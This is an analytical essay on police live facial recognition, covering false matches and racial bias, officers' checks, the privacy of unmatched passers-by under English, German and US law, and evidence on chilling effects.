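Police could deal with the known cases with little effort. Essex Police can already attach a note to a watchlist entry when the person's face has changed, to warn officers that a match may be unreliable. A similar note could record that the wanted man has a brother who looks like him, particularly when the brother is the victim in the case and the police already have his name.

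### Race, sex and age

Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. The claim about significance seems wrong if the comparison is with the people who walked past. Eight or more out of ten would happen by chance more than one time in 20 only if at least about half of passers-by were Black, and no London borough came close to that share in the 2021 census.

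The software may not be the whole cause, because the make-up of a watchlist also affects who gets wrongly flagged. If a list contains many young Black men, a young Black man who walks past has more faces to be mistaken for. The police who compile the list would then share responsibility with the software's supplier.

In tests of live systems, differences by race and sex depend on the threshold. According to the Met's evidence to the High Court, the 2023 test found no statistically significant difference by race or sex at a threshold of 0.6. But Tony Mansfield, who ran the test, told MPs that at low thresholds the system "starts showing a bias against Black males and females combined", Biometric Update reported. He did not think police used such settings.

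The Corsight test in 2026 gave a similar result. With 180,000 people listed and a threshold of 45, the system wrongly flagged Black walkers in 3.52 per cent of passages and white walkers in 0.12 per cent. At a threshold of 40, women had false alerts nearly three times as often as men, and people in their twenties had more than any other age group. The National Physical Laboratory considered the software equitable at 55 and above, where the differences were no longer statistically significant. That result is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the test produced only seven false alerts at 55 and could have missed a large difference. Three people triggered those alerts, a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man.

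Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) goes further than the tests allow by stating that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The Cambridge trial had six false matches, and four of them were of Black participants, who were a quarter of the sample. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* quotes the trial's report as saying this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If every participant were equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance of four or more out of six would be about 4 per cent. Six errors are too few to settle the matter, but they point in the same direction as the London figures and the laboratory's results at lower thresholds.

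The Cambridge researchers also found that the system correctly recognised men on the list more often than women. It recognised about ten more Black people than white people for every hundred of each on the list. In the laboratory's test, too, Black men had the highest rate (94 per cent) and white men the lowest (86 per cent), but that difference was not statistically significant. A racial difference in recognition is unfair, even though a wanted person has no right to be overlooked. If the cameras are more likely to find a Black suspect than a white one wanted for the same offence, the police will arrest more Black suspects than they otherwise would, and Black and white victims of crime will not get the same service.

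In response, the force paused its deployments and had the supplier revise the software. It says its past results show no disparity in alerts, stops or arrests. Those results cannot settle the question, because they leave out the people the system missed, and Essex does not normally record the ethnicity of the people on its lists. Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the supplier has since announced 353,000 scans without a false match. At the force's earlier rate of one false alert in about 650,000 faces, that many scans without a false alert was more likely than not, so the result is weak evidence that the software has improved.

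Other well-known findings of bias concern searches of stored images. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database, and in December 2025 the Home Office acknowledged bias in it. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated artificial faces and degraded them with blur, poor lighting and low resolution to imitate the pictures investigators often have. They found higher error rates for women and for Black people, and the highest for Black women. This makes the live results more believable, since Black women also had the most false alerts in the Corsight test. But the study used different software on still images, so its error rates cannot be applied to live street cameras.

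### What officers add

Under the Met's policy, officers comparing the two pictures after an alert should consider whether lighting, the angle of the face or some other factor may have caused the alert. The policy does not allow an alert to lead automatically to a stop, but officers are generally expected to speak to the person.

This check prevents arrests much better than it prevents stops. Of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, officers spoke to six, each for less than five minutes, and arrested nobody. They did not stop the other four, though some of these may have walked away before officers could reach them. Holgate and Farbey give a similar count for January to October 2025, when officers made no contact in four of 12 cases.

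False alerts can mislead even careful officers. The software has already discarded nearly all the faces that look nothing like anyone on the list, so the false alerts that reach an officer are the most deceptive out of many millions of comparisons. Essex staff who reviewed two of the force's false alerts from August 2025 saw strong similarities between the person stopped and the picture. Human observers also make far more mistakes than algorithms in comparable tests, according to Policing Insight. An officer with seconds to compare two similar strangers on a phone in a crowd is poorly placed to correct the software.

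Officers may also trust the alert over their own eyes. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, their response to the Home Office, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues argue that the law should prevent police from deferring to the software and becoming the "long arm of the algorithm". In Thompson's case the officers did doubt the match, but they continued the stop, and he had to produce evidence of who he was, although nobody in Britain has to carry identity papers.

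Live facial recognition at least lets the person dispute a match face to face. Wilding and Booth reported a retrospective case in which police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Officers check retrospective matches too, but at a desk, without the person present.

Forces could measure how well their officers judge alerts by having a second officer compare the pictures without being told the score, and by occasionally mixing in pairs of pictures known to show different people. This would also measure how often officers wrongly reject a correct alert, for example by deciding that a missing child is somebody else and letting her walk on. The published figures do not cover this mistake.

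## Privacy in public: what is taken from people who are not matched

Shaun Thompson can describe what he lost when officers stopped him near London Bridge, but nearly everyone else who passes a live camera has no such loss to describe. If they lose some privacy, they lose it during a scan that takes less than a second.

Many defenders of live facial recognition think that people who are not matched lose no privacy. They argue that anyone in the street can already see a passer-by's face, that no human sees the data the software takes from it, and that the police keep nothing afterwards. UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* argues that if a force could station dozens of officers with photographic memories at a festival to watch for 800 wanted people, and nobody could fairly complain, then nobody should complain about a computer that does the same work for less money.

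### A face that anyone can see

Under English law, the police can photograph people in the street without interfering with their right to private life. But the High Court held in 2019, in a case about South Wales Police that Holgate and Farbey summarise, that extracting unique data from a face and comparing it with a watchlist is an interference, even if the police discard the data almost at once. This data can identify a person, whereas a stranger who glances at a face usually learns very little from it.

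When that case reached the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the judges compared faces with fingerprints. Faces and fingertips are both generally visible to other people. The difference the judges noted counts against the cameras, because police can take facial data from large crowds without force and without anyone's co-operation or knowledge. People also leave fingerprints on the glasses they drink from. Few would accept that officers could dust all the glasses in a café, check the prints against a list and then wash the glasses, just because the customers had left their prints in the open.

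The blog's comparison with officers who have photographic memories is harder to answer. If one officer recognises a wanted man in a crowd, the people around him lose nothing, and it is not obvious why that should change with fifty such officers. But no force has ever had them. An officer would have needed more than 120,000 hours to check the 26,343 faces that the Met scanned at King's Cross in one day against a list of 17,000 people, at one second per pair. Police chiefs never had to decide whether to check everybody, because they could not have done it. The comparison suggests that no single passer-by would suffer much from such a force, but it does not show whether people would want to live with one. Some might well object to officers who looked hard at every face and ran through a list of names, even if the officers never spoke.

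### A check that no person sees

A person cannot make sense of a facial template by reading it, and nobody at South Wales Police could access the templates of people who were not matched. This removes several of the usual harms of being watched, such as being gossiped about or judged. But the police have still used the software to check whether a passer-by is one of the people they want, and they can act on the result without looking at her.

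A face scan works only because the template it makes belongs to one particular person. A metal detector at a courthouse door also examines everyone, but it does not need to know who anybody is, and hardly anyone feels that it invades their privacy.

### What the police keep

Police delete the templates of people who are not matched but keep the video for longer. South Wales Police kept the CCTV feed for 31 days, and the Met delete their footage within the same period, with some exceptions. During that time the police have a recording of the people who walked past, as they would with any CCTV camera, and if the faces are clear they could make new templates from it with retrospective facial recognition. Whether officers could undo the blurring of unmatched faces therefore matters nearly as much as whether the templates are deleted.

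Deletion also depends on the police. The Court of Appeal regarded automatic and almost instant deletion as crucial, and indicated that a force's policy should require it, but a passer-by cannot check that it has happened. Edward Bridges, the civil liberties campaigner who brought the case, could say only that he had been close enough to the cameras for the software to scan him, because a system that deletes unmatched data leaves no template to prove the scan took place.

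Even if the police deleted all data on people who were not matched, they would still have checked those people. If officers stood at both ends of a high street, compared the name on everyone's identity card with a list, then handed the card back and forgot it, they would keep no record and nobody would be worse off except for the delay. Most people in Britain would still feel that the police had done something to them. A face scan removes the delay and the awkwardness, which is a real improvement, but the police still check everyone in the street.

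### "Negligible": the English answer

Bridges complained about two deployments in Cardiff. On 21 December 2017 police parked a van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, and ran the cameras from 8 am to 4 pm with 919 people on three watchlists. They had ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and made two arrests. Bridges said he was six to ten feet from the van and had seen no sign about the cameras before he got that close. The other deployment was at a defence industry exhibition in March 2018, where the cameras correctly picked out one person who had made a bomb threat at the same event the year before. Police arrested nobody there.

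The Court of Appeal found the force's use of the cameras unlawful because its rules left officers too much discretion. The judges also considered whether the two deployments had been proportionate, although they did not strictly need to. Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, argued that the court should count the effect on everyone present, not only his client. The judges refused, saying that Bridges had based his claim on what the police did to him and that the impact on the others was in any case "as negligible" as the impact on him. A very slight impact, they said, "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

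There is a respectable moral argument for scanning faces in public to find a missing child. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many viewers there are, because no number of small disappointments adds up to a reason to leave a man in agony. If the police are looking for a child abducted two hours ago, the passers-by are in much the same position as the viewers. None of them has a complaint that comes close to the child's, and there is something wrong with adding up their complaints until they outweigh hers.

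The same reasoning is much less persuasive when the benefits are also small and spread across many cases. Most of the people live cameras find are not abducted children. If police scan a crowd to find several people who missed hearings for shoplifting, the case for scanning depends on adding up modest benefits, and it is hard to see why the modest harms should not be added up too. The judges weighed the effect on one man against the interests of the whole community. By that method, a measure that affects each person slightly would pass the test whether it affected a thousand people or the whole country.

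The judgment is also uneven in how it treats the number of people affected. The judges wanted clearer rules than ordinary photography would require, partly because the cameras processed the data of a large number of people, nearly all of no interest to the police. But they did not take that number into account when they weighed the effect on the public, though they said a court might have to consider everyone affected if somebody challenged a general measure such as a policy or a statute.

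They also did not consider people whom police scan repeatedly. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a thousand torturers who each increase a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice, but who together leave the victim in agony. Scans are not torture, but their effects may add up in the same way for a commuter who passes a camera every morning, even if each scan hardly matters.

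Holgate and Farbey still relied on the 2020 remark in April 2026 when they considered how strictly to judge the Met's policy, although the claimants in that case had not raised proportionality.

### The German answer, before and after 2018

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has dealt with the same question about cars. Police cameras read every passing number plate and compare it with a list of wanted plates, and nearly all produce no match. In its first ruling, summarised in *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), the court struck down two state laws as too vague and too broad. But, in reasoning very close to the "no harm" argument, it held that drivers whose plates did not match suffered no interference, provided that the police made the comparison promptly and deleted the data at once, anonymously and without trace.

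A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria, who drove regularly on Bavarian motorways, tested this view by asking the courts to stop the police from reading his plates. He lost in three courts. The last, the Federal Administrative Court, reasoned that neither a check without a match nor a false match would interfere with his rights, and that a correct match was impossible because his plate was not on any list. It therefore did not consider whether the Bavarian law was constitutional.

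In *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), the Federal Constitutional Court abandoned its 2008 view, mainly because the police intend to check every car that passes. A search that left out innocent drivers could not find the guilty, the court reasoned, so the police have a specific interest in each driver's data, even if only for a moment. By contrast, the court finds no interference when an electronic system collects a stranger's data by accident and the authorities have no interest in it and delete it immediately.

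The judges of the Federal Constitutional Court also rejected each premise of the "no harm" argument. Drivers keep their protection even though anyone can see their plates. Automatic analysis does not soften the measure, since it greatly extends what the police can do. The absence of consequences does not settle the matter either, because drivers can continue unhindered only if the police records contain nothing relevant against them. In a free society, the judges wrote, people should in principle be able to move about "without having to prove their integrity as law-abiding citizens". They decided this point by five votes to two.

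A weakness in this reasoning is that an officer on patrol who remembers the faces on the morning's wanted list also lets people pass only because they are not on it, yet nobody thinks she interferes with the rights of everyone she sees. The judges' best reply is that she does not collect personal data about each person. They made a similar distinction for red-light cameras, which record a driver's data only after an offence.

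### What turns on the answer

The English and German judges both treat a scan without a match as an interference, but they disagree about its weight. The Federal Constitutional Court took account of many of the facts that impressed the English judges: number plates are in public view, the check takes seconds, and most drivers suffer no consequences. But it also weighed the number of people who had given no reason for a check, the secrecy of the Bavarian system, and the feeling of being watched that mass checks can produce. It concluded that the interference was of considerable weight.

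In Germany, the police therefore need a statute that sets limits in advance. They may check plates only to protect interests of at least considerable weight, such as life, liberty or valuable property, and they must choose the records they compare with the plates to suit the purpose of each check. The general interest in finding wanted people does not justify checks on everyone who passes. In Britain the police need no such statute, and because judges call the effect on people who are not matched negligible, a court has little to weigh against an arrest.

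Within a day of the publication of the court's decision in February 2019, Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner called on the state to switch off a pilot scheme that measured drivers' average speed over a stretch of road (LfD Niedersachsen, *Landesbeauftragte fordert*, 2019). She argued that the scheme had lost its legal basis because the court had fundamentally changed its view of when an interference occurs, and that the legislature would now have to act.

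Although the judges recognised an interference, they upheld most of the Bavarian rules on number plate checks, including checks at places where the police had specific information that offenders gathered. They required a reason for each check and a record of it.

By this reasoning, scanning faces should count as a more serious intrusion than scanning number plates. The judges noted that a plate identifies a person only indirectly and, unlike a face, is not a highly personal feature. The handbook *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector* also draws on the plate ruling for guidelines on facial recognition, on the basis that they apply with even greater force. Drivers can also avoid plate checks by leaving the car at home, but people take their faces everywhere. However, the judges found the Bavarian checks more serious partly because the cameras were hidden, and that would not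 apply to an openly announced deployment, such as those where British police put up signs.

### Obscurity

Philosophers and legal theorists have tried to explain what people in the street lose when a camera scans their face. The best-known answer in the debate about facial recognition comes from the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger. They start from obscurity, a kind of privacy that does not depend on secrecy. Hartzog's *On the Right to Obscurity* describes it as the protection people have when others find it hard to obtain information about them or to interpret it correctly. Someone walking to a clinic or a protest is in full view, but finding out who she is would normally take so much effort that nobody tries.

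The argument is partly economic. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), which Hartzog and Selinger wrote with Johanna Gunawan, borrows from the legal scholar Harry Surden the idea that high costs can protect people as a legal right would. When identifying strangers was expensive, people relied on that expense for privacy, and legislatures did not need to forbid the practice. A new technology that removes the expense can therefore end the protection without anyone voting to end it.

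The three writers also respond directly to the word "negligible". They call a small intrusion a "nick", meaning one with a "reasonably low or negligible risk of immediate harm". The law ignores nicks because none is serious enough, but people get used to them, until what seemed outrageous ten years earlier seems normal. The writers accept that slippery slope arguments are often fallacious, but think this one is sound because the law judges intrusions by what people expect, and each tolerated intrusion lowers the privacy people expect next time.

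The strongest objection to the argument that live facial recognition takes away people's obscurity is that people who produce no match keep it. After the scan, the police do not know who they are or that they were there. *To be a face in the crowd* (Kaplan, 2023) argues that facial recognition ends the anonymity of video surveillance and lets those who run it build detailed psychological profiles. That is a serious worry about systems that store identities, but it doesn't apply to a system that compares a face with a list and then deletes it. Fugitives do lose their obscurity, but a convicted murderer has no right to a good hiding place.

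Defenders of obscurity can answer that an unmatched passer-by is now obscure only because the police have not put her on a list, whereas before she was also protected by the effort it took to find anyone in a crowd. I find this only partly convincing as a claim about her, but much more convincing as a claim about her city, where it has become easy to find anyone. Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that an individual's consent cannot protect interests that people hold together, so a sign beside the van would not answer their complaint. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, argues that only a ban will do, because even benign uses help to make the technology normal. A ban would mean giving up the use of facial recognition to search for an abducted child, and the argument for it depends on a prediction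 that limits will fail.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), the American philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argues that every social setting has norms about how information should flow, and that privacy depends on following them rather than on keeping information hidden. The norms cover whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it moves. If a patient tells her doctor about an illness in confidence and the doctor tells her employer, the doctor breaks the norm, even though the patient had already disclosed the facts.

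In Nissenbaum's account, privacy on the street depends on the street's own norms, not on whether the street is public or private. Strangers may look at one another in passing, and an officer may recognise a man she has arrested before, but nobody expects a stranger to measure their face and check it against a list of 17,000 people. A live scan sends a new kind of information to a new recipient on new terms, which on this account is enough to create a presumption against it. The presumption can be overcome if the new flow of information serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old one did.

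Nissenbaum's theory explains why "the face is visible anyway" sounds like a poor excuse. Its weakness is that it relies on existing norms. If cameras stay on lampposts for ten years, people may come to expect them, and the scan would then fit the norms of the street. Nissenbaum responds by requiring that the new practice itself be assessed, as well as its familiarity. But the result then depends mostly on that assessment, and two people who agree about the norms can still disagree about whether finding a murderer is worth breaking them. People also want safety from a street, so a deployment to find a missing child might well pass her test while a routine one failed it.

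### Exposure to unchecked power

Another account starts from freedom. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree when somebody else has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master who rarely gives orders is still unfree. Andrew Roberts applies this idea in *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015), arguing that when others can learn things about us without our control, they gain power over us, and we are less free whether or not they use it.

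This is the most direct challenge to the claim that nothing is kept. Who could stop the police from keeping templates in future matters more than the fact that they deleted past ones. If the force could lengthen the list, save the templates or move the camera to the door of a mosque by changing its own rules, then everyone who passes depends on its goodwill. The English judges Holgate and Farbey make a related point by quoting Lord Bingham, a former senior judge, who said that the public must not be vulnerable to officials acting on "personal whim, caprice, malice, predilection" or for some improper purpose.

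The best objection to the republican account is that it would also condemn ordinary police powers. Police officers can already arrest people, and in some cases shoot them, so citizens depend on their restraint every day. Republican theorists reply that a power does not dominate people when law and democratic institutions effectively control it. But if that is right, a good statute with an independent watchdog would remove their objection to live scanning, and the passer-by would have lost nothing. Some people will find that hard to accept because they think checking everyone takes something from those checked, even when it is lawful.

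I think the republican account comes closest to identifying what people lose when the software does not match them. It doesn't depend on the claim that a deleted template reveals their secrets. It also gives a reason to treat the four imagined searches differently, since a one-day search for a named child gives the police much less open-ended power than a standing list of everyone the courts want.

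### The American starting point

American courts, by contrast, first have to decide whether the police carried out a search at all, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The usual test is whether a person expected privacy and whether society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Justice Harlan proposed this test in *Katz v. United States* (1967), in his own opinion rather than the majority's, as Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* points out. If there was no search, the amendment does not require the police to justify what they did.

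For a long time, people in public places had very little legal protection for their privacy. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a car with the help of a radio beeper. The US Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads had "no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another" (quoted by the Federalist Society), since anyone could have watched him drive past.

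*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) changed this for long records of movement. Police had obtained phone company data that showed where a robbery suspect had been over seven days. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements, including those in public. Following someone for a week used to be difficult and costly, so people could assume that the police would rarely do it. This reasoning is close to the argument from obscurity. But according to the official summary, the decision is narrow and does not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras.

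The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a credit union in Virginia, police used a warrant to obtain Google's records of phones near the building, and eventually about two hours of one man's locations. The government argued that such a short period revealed too little to count. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment's protection does not depend on how much the police learn. Three justices dissented. Justice Alito's reasons, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), were that the period was short, the credit union was a public place, and the man had chosen to share his location with Google.

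Neither ruling concerned facial recognition, and their reasoning applies only partly to a live scan. *Chatrie* weakens the argument that a scan is too brief to matter. But the majority was worried about a database from which officials could reconstruct anyone's past movements, and a camera that deletes unmatched templates creates no such record. The government could also cite *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), which held that a drug dog's sniff around a lawfully stopped car was not a search because it could reveal only illegal drugs. When a scan finds no match, the police learn only that the software did not connect the person with anyone on the list. The unmatched passer-by, whose rights were the whole issue in Germany, would probably have one of the weaker claims in an American court.

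*Privacy Nicks* mainly criticises another weakness of the American test. If the law protects only what people reasonably expect, the police can reduce the protection by scanning people until they expect it. The U.S. Supreme Court might prevent this by relying on an older promise, which Kagan repeated, to preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. An eighteenth-century constable might have recognised a wanted man in the market, but he could not have checked everyone there against a list of thousands. A judge who took that comparison seriously could find that a live scan is a search. If a live scan is not a search, the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches does not require the police to have any reason for scanning a crowd, and the limits would have to come from legislators.

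## The chilling effect: does being scanned change what people do?

Someone whose face the software never matches may still stay away from a demonstration because of the cameras. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, which means that people refrain from lawful acts because someone is watching them, or because they think someone may be.

The definition leaves out two other reactions. A pickpocket who avoids Croydon is refraining from a crime, and the police want the cameras to deter him. A shopper who dislikes the van but walks past it to buy her groceries may have lost some privacy, but she has still done what she meant to do.

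Other cases are harder to classify. A woman who left home by choice, and whose family has reported her missing, may avoid the town centre because she could be on a watchlist. She has committed no offence, so this is a chilling effect even if the police only want to check that she is safe. Someone wanted for shoplifting who skips a march for fear of arrest is both evading the police and giving up a right.

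How much the effect matters depends on what people give up. A detour to avoid a camera takes a minute, but a person who stops going to political meetings or to a mosque loses something important, and so do the people who would have met her there.

### From a German census to police cameras

The term "chilling effect" comes from American law. *Book review* (Chen, 2026) recounts how the US Supreme Court used it in the 1950s and 1960s to strike down anti-communist laws that frightened people out of lawful speech. The best-known European statement of the idea is the West German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), which concerned a census. West Germany planned in 1983 to question everyone about their home, work and religious membership, fine those who refused, and let officials correct the civil registers with some of the answers. The court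 upheld the questions but struck down the rules that let officials pass on people's answers for administrative purposes.

The judges worried that computers let officials store personal data indefinitely, retrieve it within seconds and combine it into a profile. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will try not to attract attention. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends an assembly, and fears trouble as a result, might decide not to go. The judges thought this harms the common good as well as the individual, because a democracy depends on citizens taking part.

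The judges cited no evidence for this prediction about how people behave when records are kept. A live scan that deletes unmatched templates leaves no list of who attended, so the judges' reasoning applies most directly to people who do not know about the deletion or do not believe it happens because they cannot check.

American judges have asked for more proof of harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that people who objected to the US Army's monitoring of civilian political activity could not sue merely because the monitoring discouraged them. They had to show a specific harm or the threat of one. The ruling "sharply curtailed" the chilling-effect doctrine for protest surveillance, according to the *Columbia Law Review* article *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*. The requirement is hard to meet, because the people whom surveillance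 affects most are those who stayed at home, and nobody counts them. But the German approach can lead a court to restrict a police method because of an effect that nobody has shown to exist.

### Fear of punishment or the habit of fitting in

Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, argues in *Chilling Effects* (2025) that lawyers have misunderstood how the effect works. His theory is that people who feel watched tend to conform to the norms of their group, often without noticing. He says four factors strengthen this tendency: observation, uncertainty, how personal the threat is, and the power of whoever is watching. In the usual account, people know about a law or threat, weigh the risk and decide to keep quiet. Penney told Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, that this requires conditions that often do not hold in real life.

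Live facial recognition has three of these factors. Signs tell people that the police are observing them, the police are powerful, and passers-by can't be sure that their faces don't resemble one on the list. But the scan is not personal, because the software treats everyone in the street alike. According to Penney, mass surveillance affects people, but the effect grows when they have reason to think the authorities are interested in them or their group. If he is right, most shoppers in Bath will hardly react to a camera, while an activist who believes the police have her photograph may react strongly. An average over all passers-by would then hide most of the harm.

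The theory is hard to refute, though. If people conform without knowing it, asking them will not reveal the effect, and someone who carries on as before might still have been a little bolder without the camera. Testing the theory requires evidence of what people do.

### What people do online

Penney's best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Penney compared views of 48 privacy-sensitive articles before and after the revelations, using data on more than 81 million page views, and found a significant fall. The readers did not know anyone was studying them, so the data reflect their actual behaviour. But the study relies on a single event, and interest in sensitive subjects also changes with the news. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier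 may have caused a rise in views of articles about terrorism that would soon have faded anyway.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in 41 countries, using neutral search terms for comparison. They found that searches for terms likely to embarrass the user or interest the government fell after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US surveillance. Jon Penney and Danielle Citron have since reported a similar effect on abortion-related searches after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. People then also had new criminal laws to fear, so it is harder to say how much of the change came from surveillance.

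An experiment can separate the two better. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues had 827 people, representative of German-speaking Swiss internet users, read a short news article on a sensitive topic every three days for six weeks. Each time, participants were randomly given either a version about data collection (70 per cent of the time) or one on the same topic that left it out. For example, one control article covered a new abortion ban in American states, while the data-collection version described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban.

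After reading about data collection, participants were slightly less comfortable sharing an opinion online. The drop was 0.17 points on a five-point scale, less than half the usual gap between men and women. The odds that they would look up information and paste in a link fell by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23 per cent. These last two results come closer to measuring behaviour than the first, which is only a stated feeling, because people either did the task or declined it.

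The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Wikipedia data. But the two versions of an article differed in more than surveillance, and readers may find period-tracking apps a more awkward subject than a law. The effect also seems to fade or get lost among other influences, because people who received more of the surveillance articles were not reliably less comfortable overall and differed only on searching for information.

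The earlier studies that Festic and colleagues review have mixed results. Stubenvoll and Binder taught Austrian students about data collection and found no effect on what they did. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law of 2020 and found no direct effect on expression. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but those who were afraid became more politically active. In a Swiss survey by Latzer and colleagues, between 20 and 45 per cent of people said they held back in various ways online. This is much more than the experiment suggests, but the survey covered the total effect of living with data collection, while the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder.

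The online results come from people who may expect a company or an agency to keep a record under their name. Someone walking past a police van, by contrast, can see the sign, is scanned in a second, and may have to abandon her journey to avoid the scan. These results make a small effect in the street plausible, but we can't infer its size from them.

### Interviews with people under surveillance

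The largest recent interview study, *Pushed Into the Shadows*, has much more dramatic results. Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, worked on it with the British academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, and it was published in April 2026. They gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all targets of digital surveillance. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, people described censoring themselves, avoiding assemblies and cutting off contact with others. Many did not withdraw altogether but switched to encrypted messages, chose softer language or worked less visibly.

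Romero presented her report based on the study to the UN Human Rights Council on 23 June. In *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (2026), she focuses on organisations, which most research ignores. Some spend money on digital security that they would have spent on their work. Some have withdrawn from public debate and social media to avoid being treated as criminals, which makes them less visible to donors. Others have deleted websites and archives to protect staff, losing the record of their past work. Colleagues and even relatives may keep their distance for fear of guilt by association.

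These accounts are credible about the people who gave them, but they cannot show how common the effect is. The researchers spoke only to people who had already been targeted, and those untroubled by surveillance may have had less reason to take part. The study also covers spyware, drones and infiltrated chat groups, not just facial recognition. The researchers defend this by arguing that people experience all of these as one system, so asking what each tool does is artificial. That may well be true of an activist whose phone has been hacked, but a legislator deciding whether to allow one tool needs to know what difference that tool makes.

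Where people live matters too. Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada's *Interactive Dialogue on the report of the Special Rapporteur* (2026), a statement to the same UN session, cites Iran, where the authorities use cameras to target women who resist compulsory hijab laws, and Afghanistan, where the Taliban track down peaceful activists. Fussey and Murray's earlier study, *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), drew on interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe. People in such countries have far more to fear from a camera than people in Croydon. The UN study also found serious effects under democratic governments, though the European Union's *Interactive Dialogue with Special Rapporteur* (2026), which welcomed the report, refers only to "arbitrary and unlawful surveillance".

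### Staying away from places

Few researchers have studied whether facial recognition changes people's behaviour, and none of them measured what people in a democracy do when police scan their street. The closest evidence is a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners, published in 2019 by the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advised the Mayor. In it, 38 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police were using live facial recognition.

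People often do not act on the intentions they state in polls. A teenager who says she would avoid a scanned event may go anyway when her friends do. Huge crowds passed the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, but nobody knows how many people would have come without the cameras.

Some people react to the cameras on the spot. In early 2019, a man in Romford, east London, pulled his jumper over his face as he passed the Met's cameras. Officers stopped him, and after an argument he received a £90 fine for disorderly behaviour. Anyone who heard about it would have learned that avoiding the scan could attract more attention than walking through it.

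For places of worship, the only evidence is an anecdote. A Brooklyn imam quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said people told him they would pray at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. This is close to the behaviour that worries critics of facial recognition. But the account is second-hand, and New York's police had also sent informants into mosques, so worshippers had reason to worry about more than the camera.

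The largest study of actual behaviour comes from China. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, and compared their locations with 136,330 protests and with city governments' purchases of facial recognition. Cities with more facial recognition capacity had markedly fewer protests. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to the number of protests in a city. They reduced protest only within about 200 metres in the most heavily monitored places, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

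The comparison is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may also suppress protest in other ways. Even if the technology did cause the fall, the researchers think it worked mainly by letting the authorities identify organisers and stop them before a protest grew. In that case, the fall is largely the result of repression and only partly of people holding back. Police could use facial recognition this way if they kept the footage and searched it afterwards, but not if they scanned for wanted people and deleted the rest.

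### Protest

A chilling effect would do the most damage at protests, because attending reveals a person's opinion and a demonstration depends on numbers. London's police first used live facial recognition as part of a protest operation on 16 May 2026, at the "Unite the Kingdom" march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Statewatch reported that they put the cameras in Camden, in an area marchers were likely to use. South Wales Police had done something similar in 2018, when it scanned faces at an arms exhibition while Edward Bridges was demonstrating outside.

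In Big Brother Watch's *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026), Jake Hurfurt, the campaign group's head of research, predicted two days before the march that the cameras would "put many people off expressing their views". Turnout would not have tested this, since the size of a march also depends on the weather, the news and the speakers. Researchers would have to find people who had thought about going and ask why they went or stayed away, ideally without mentioning cameras first.

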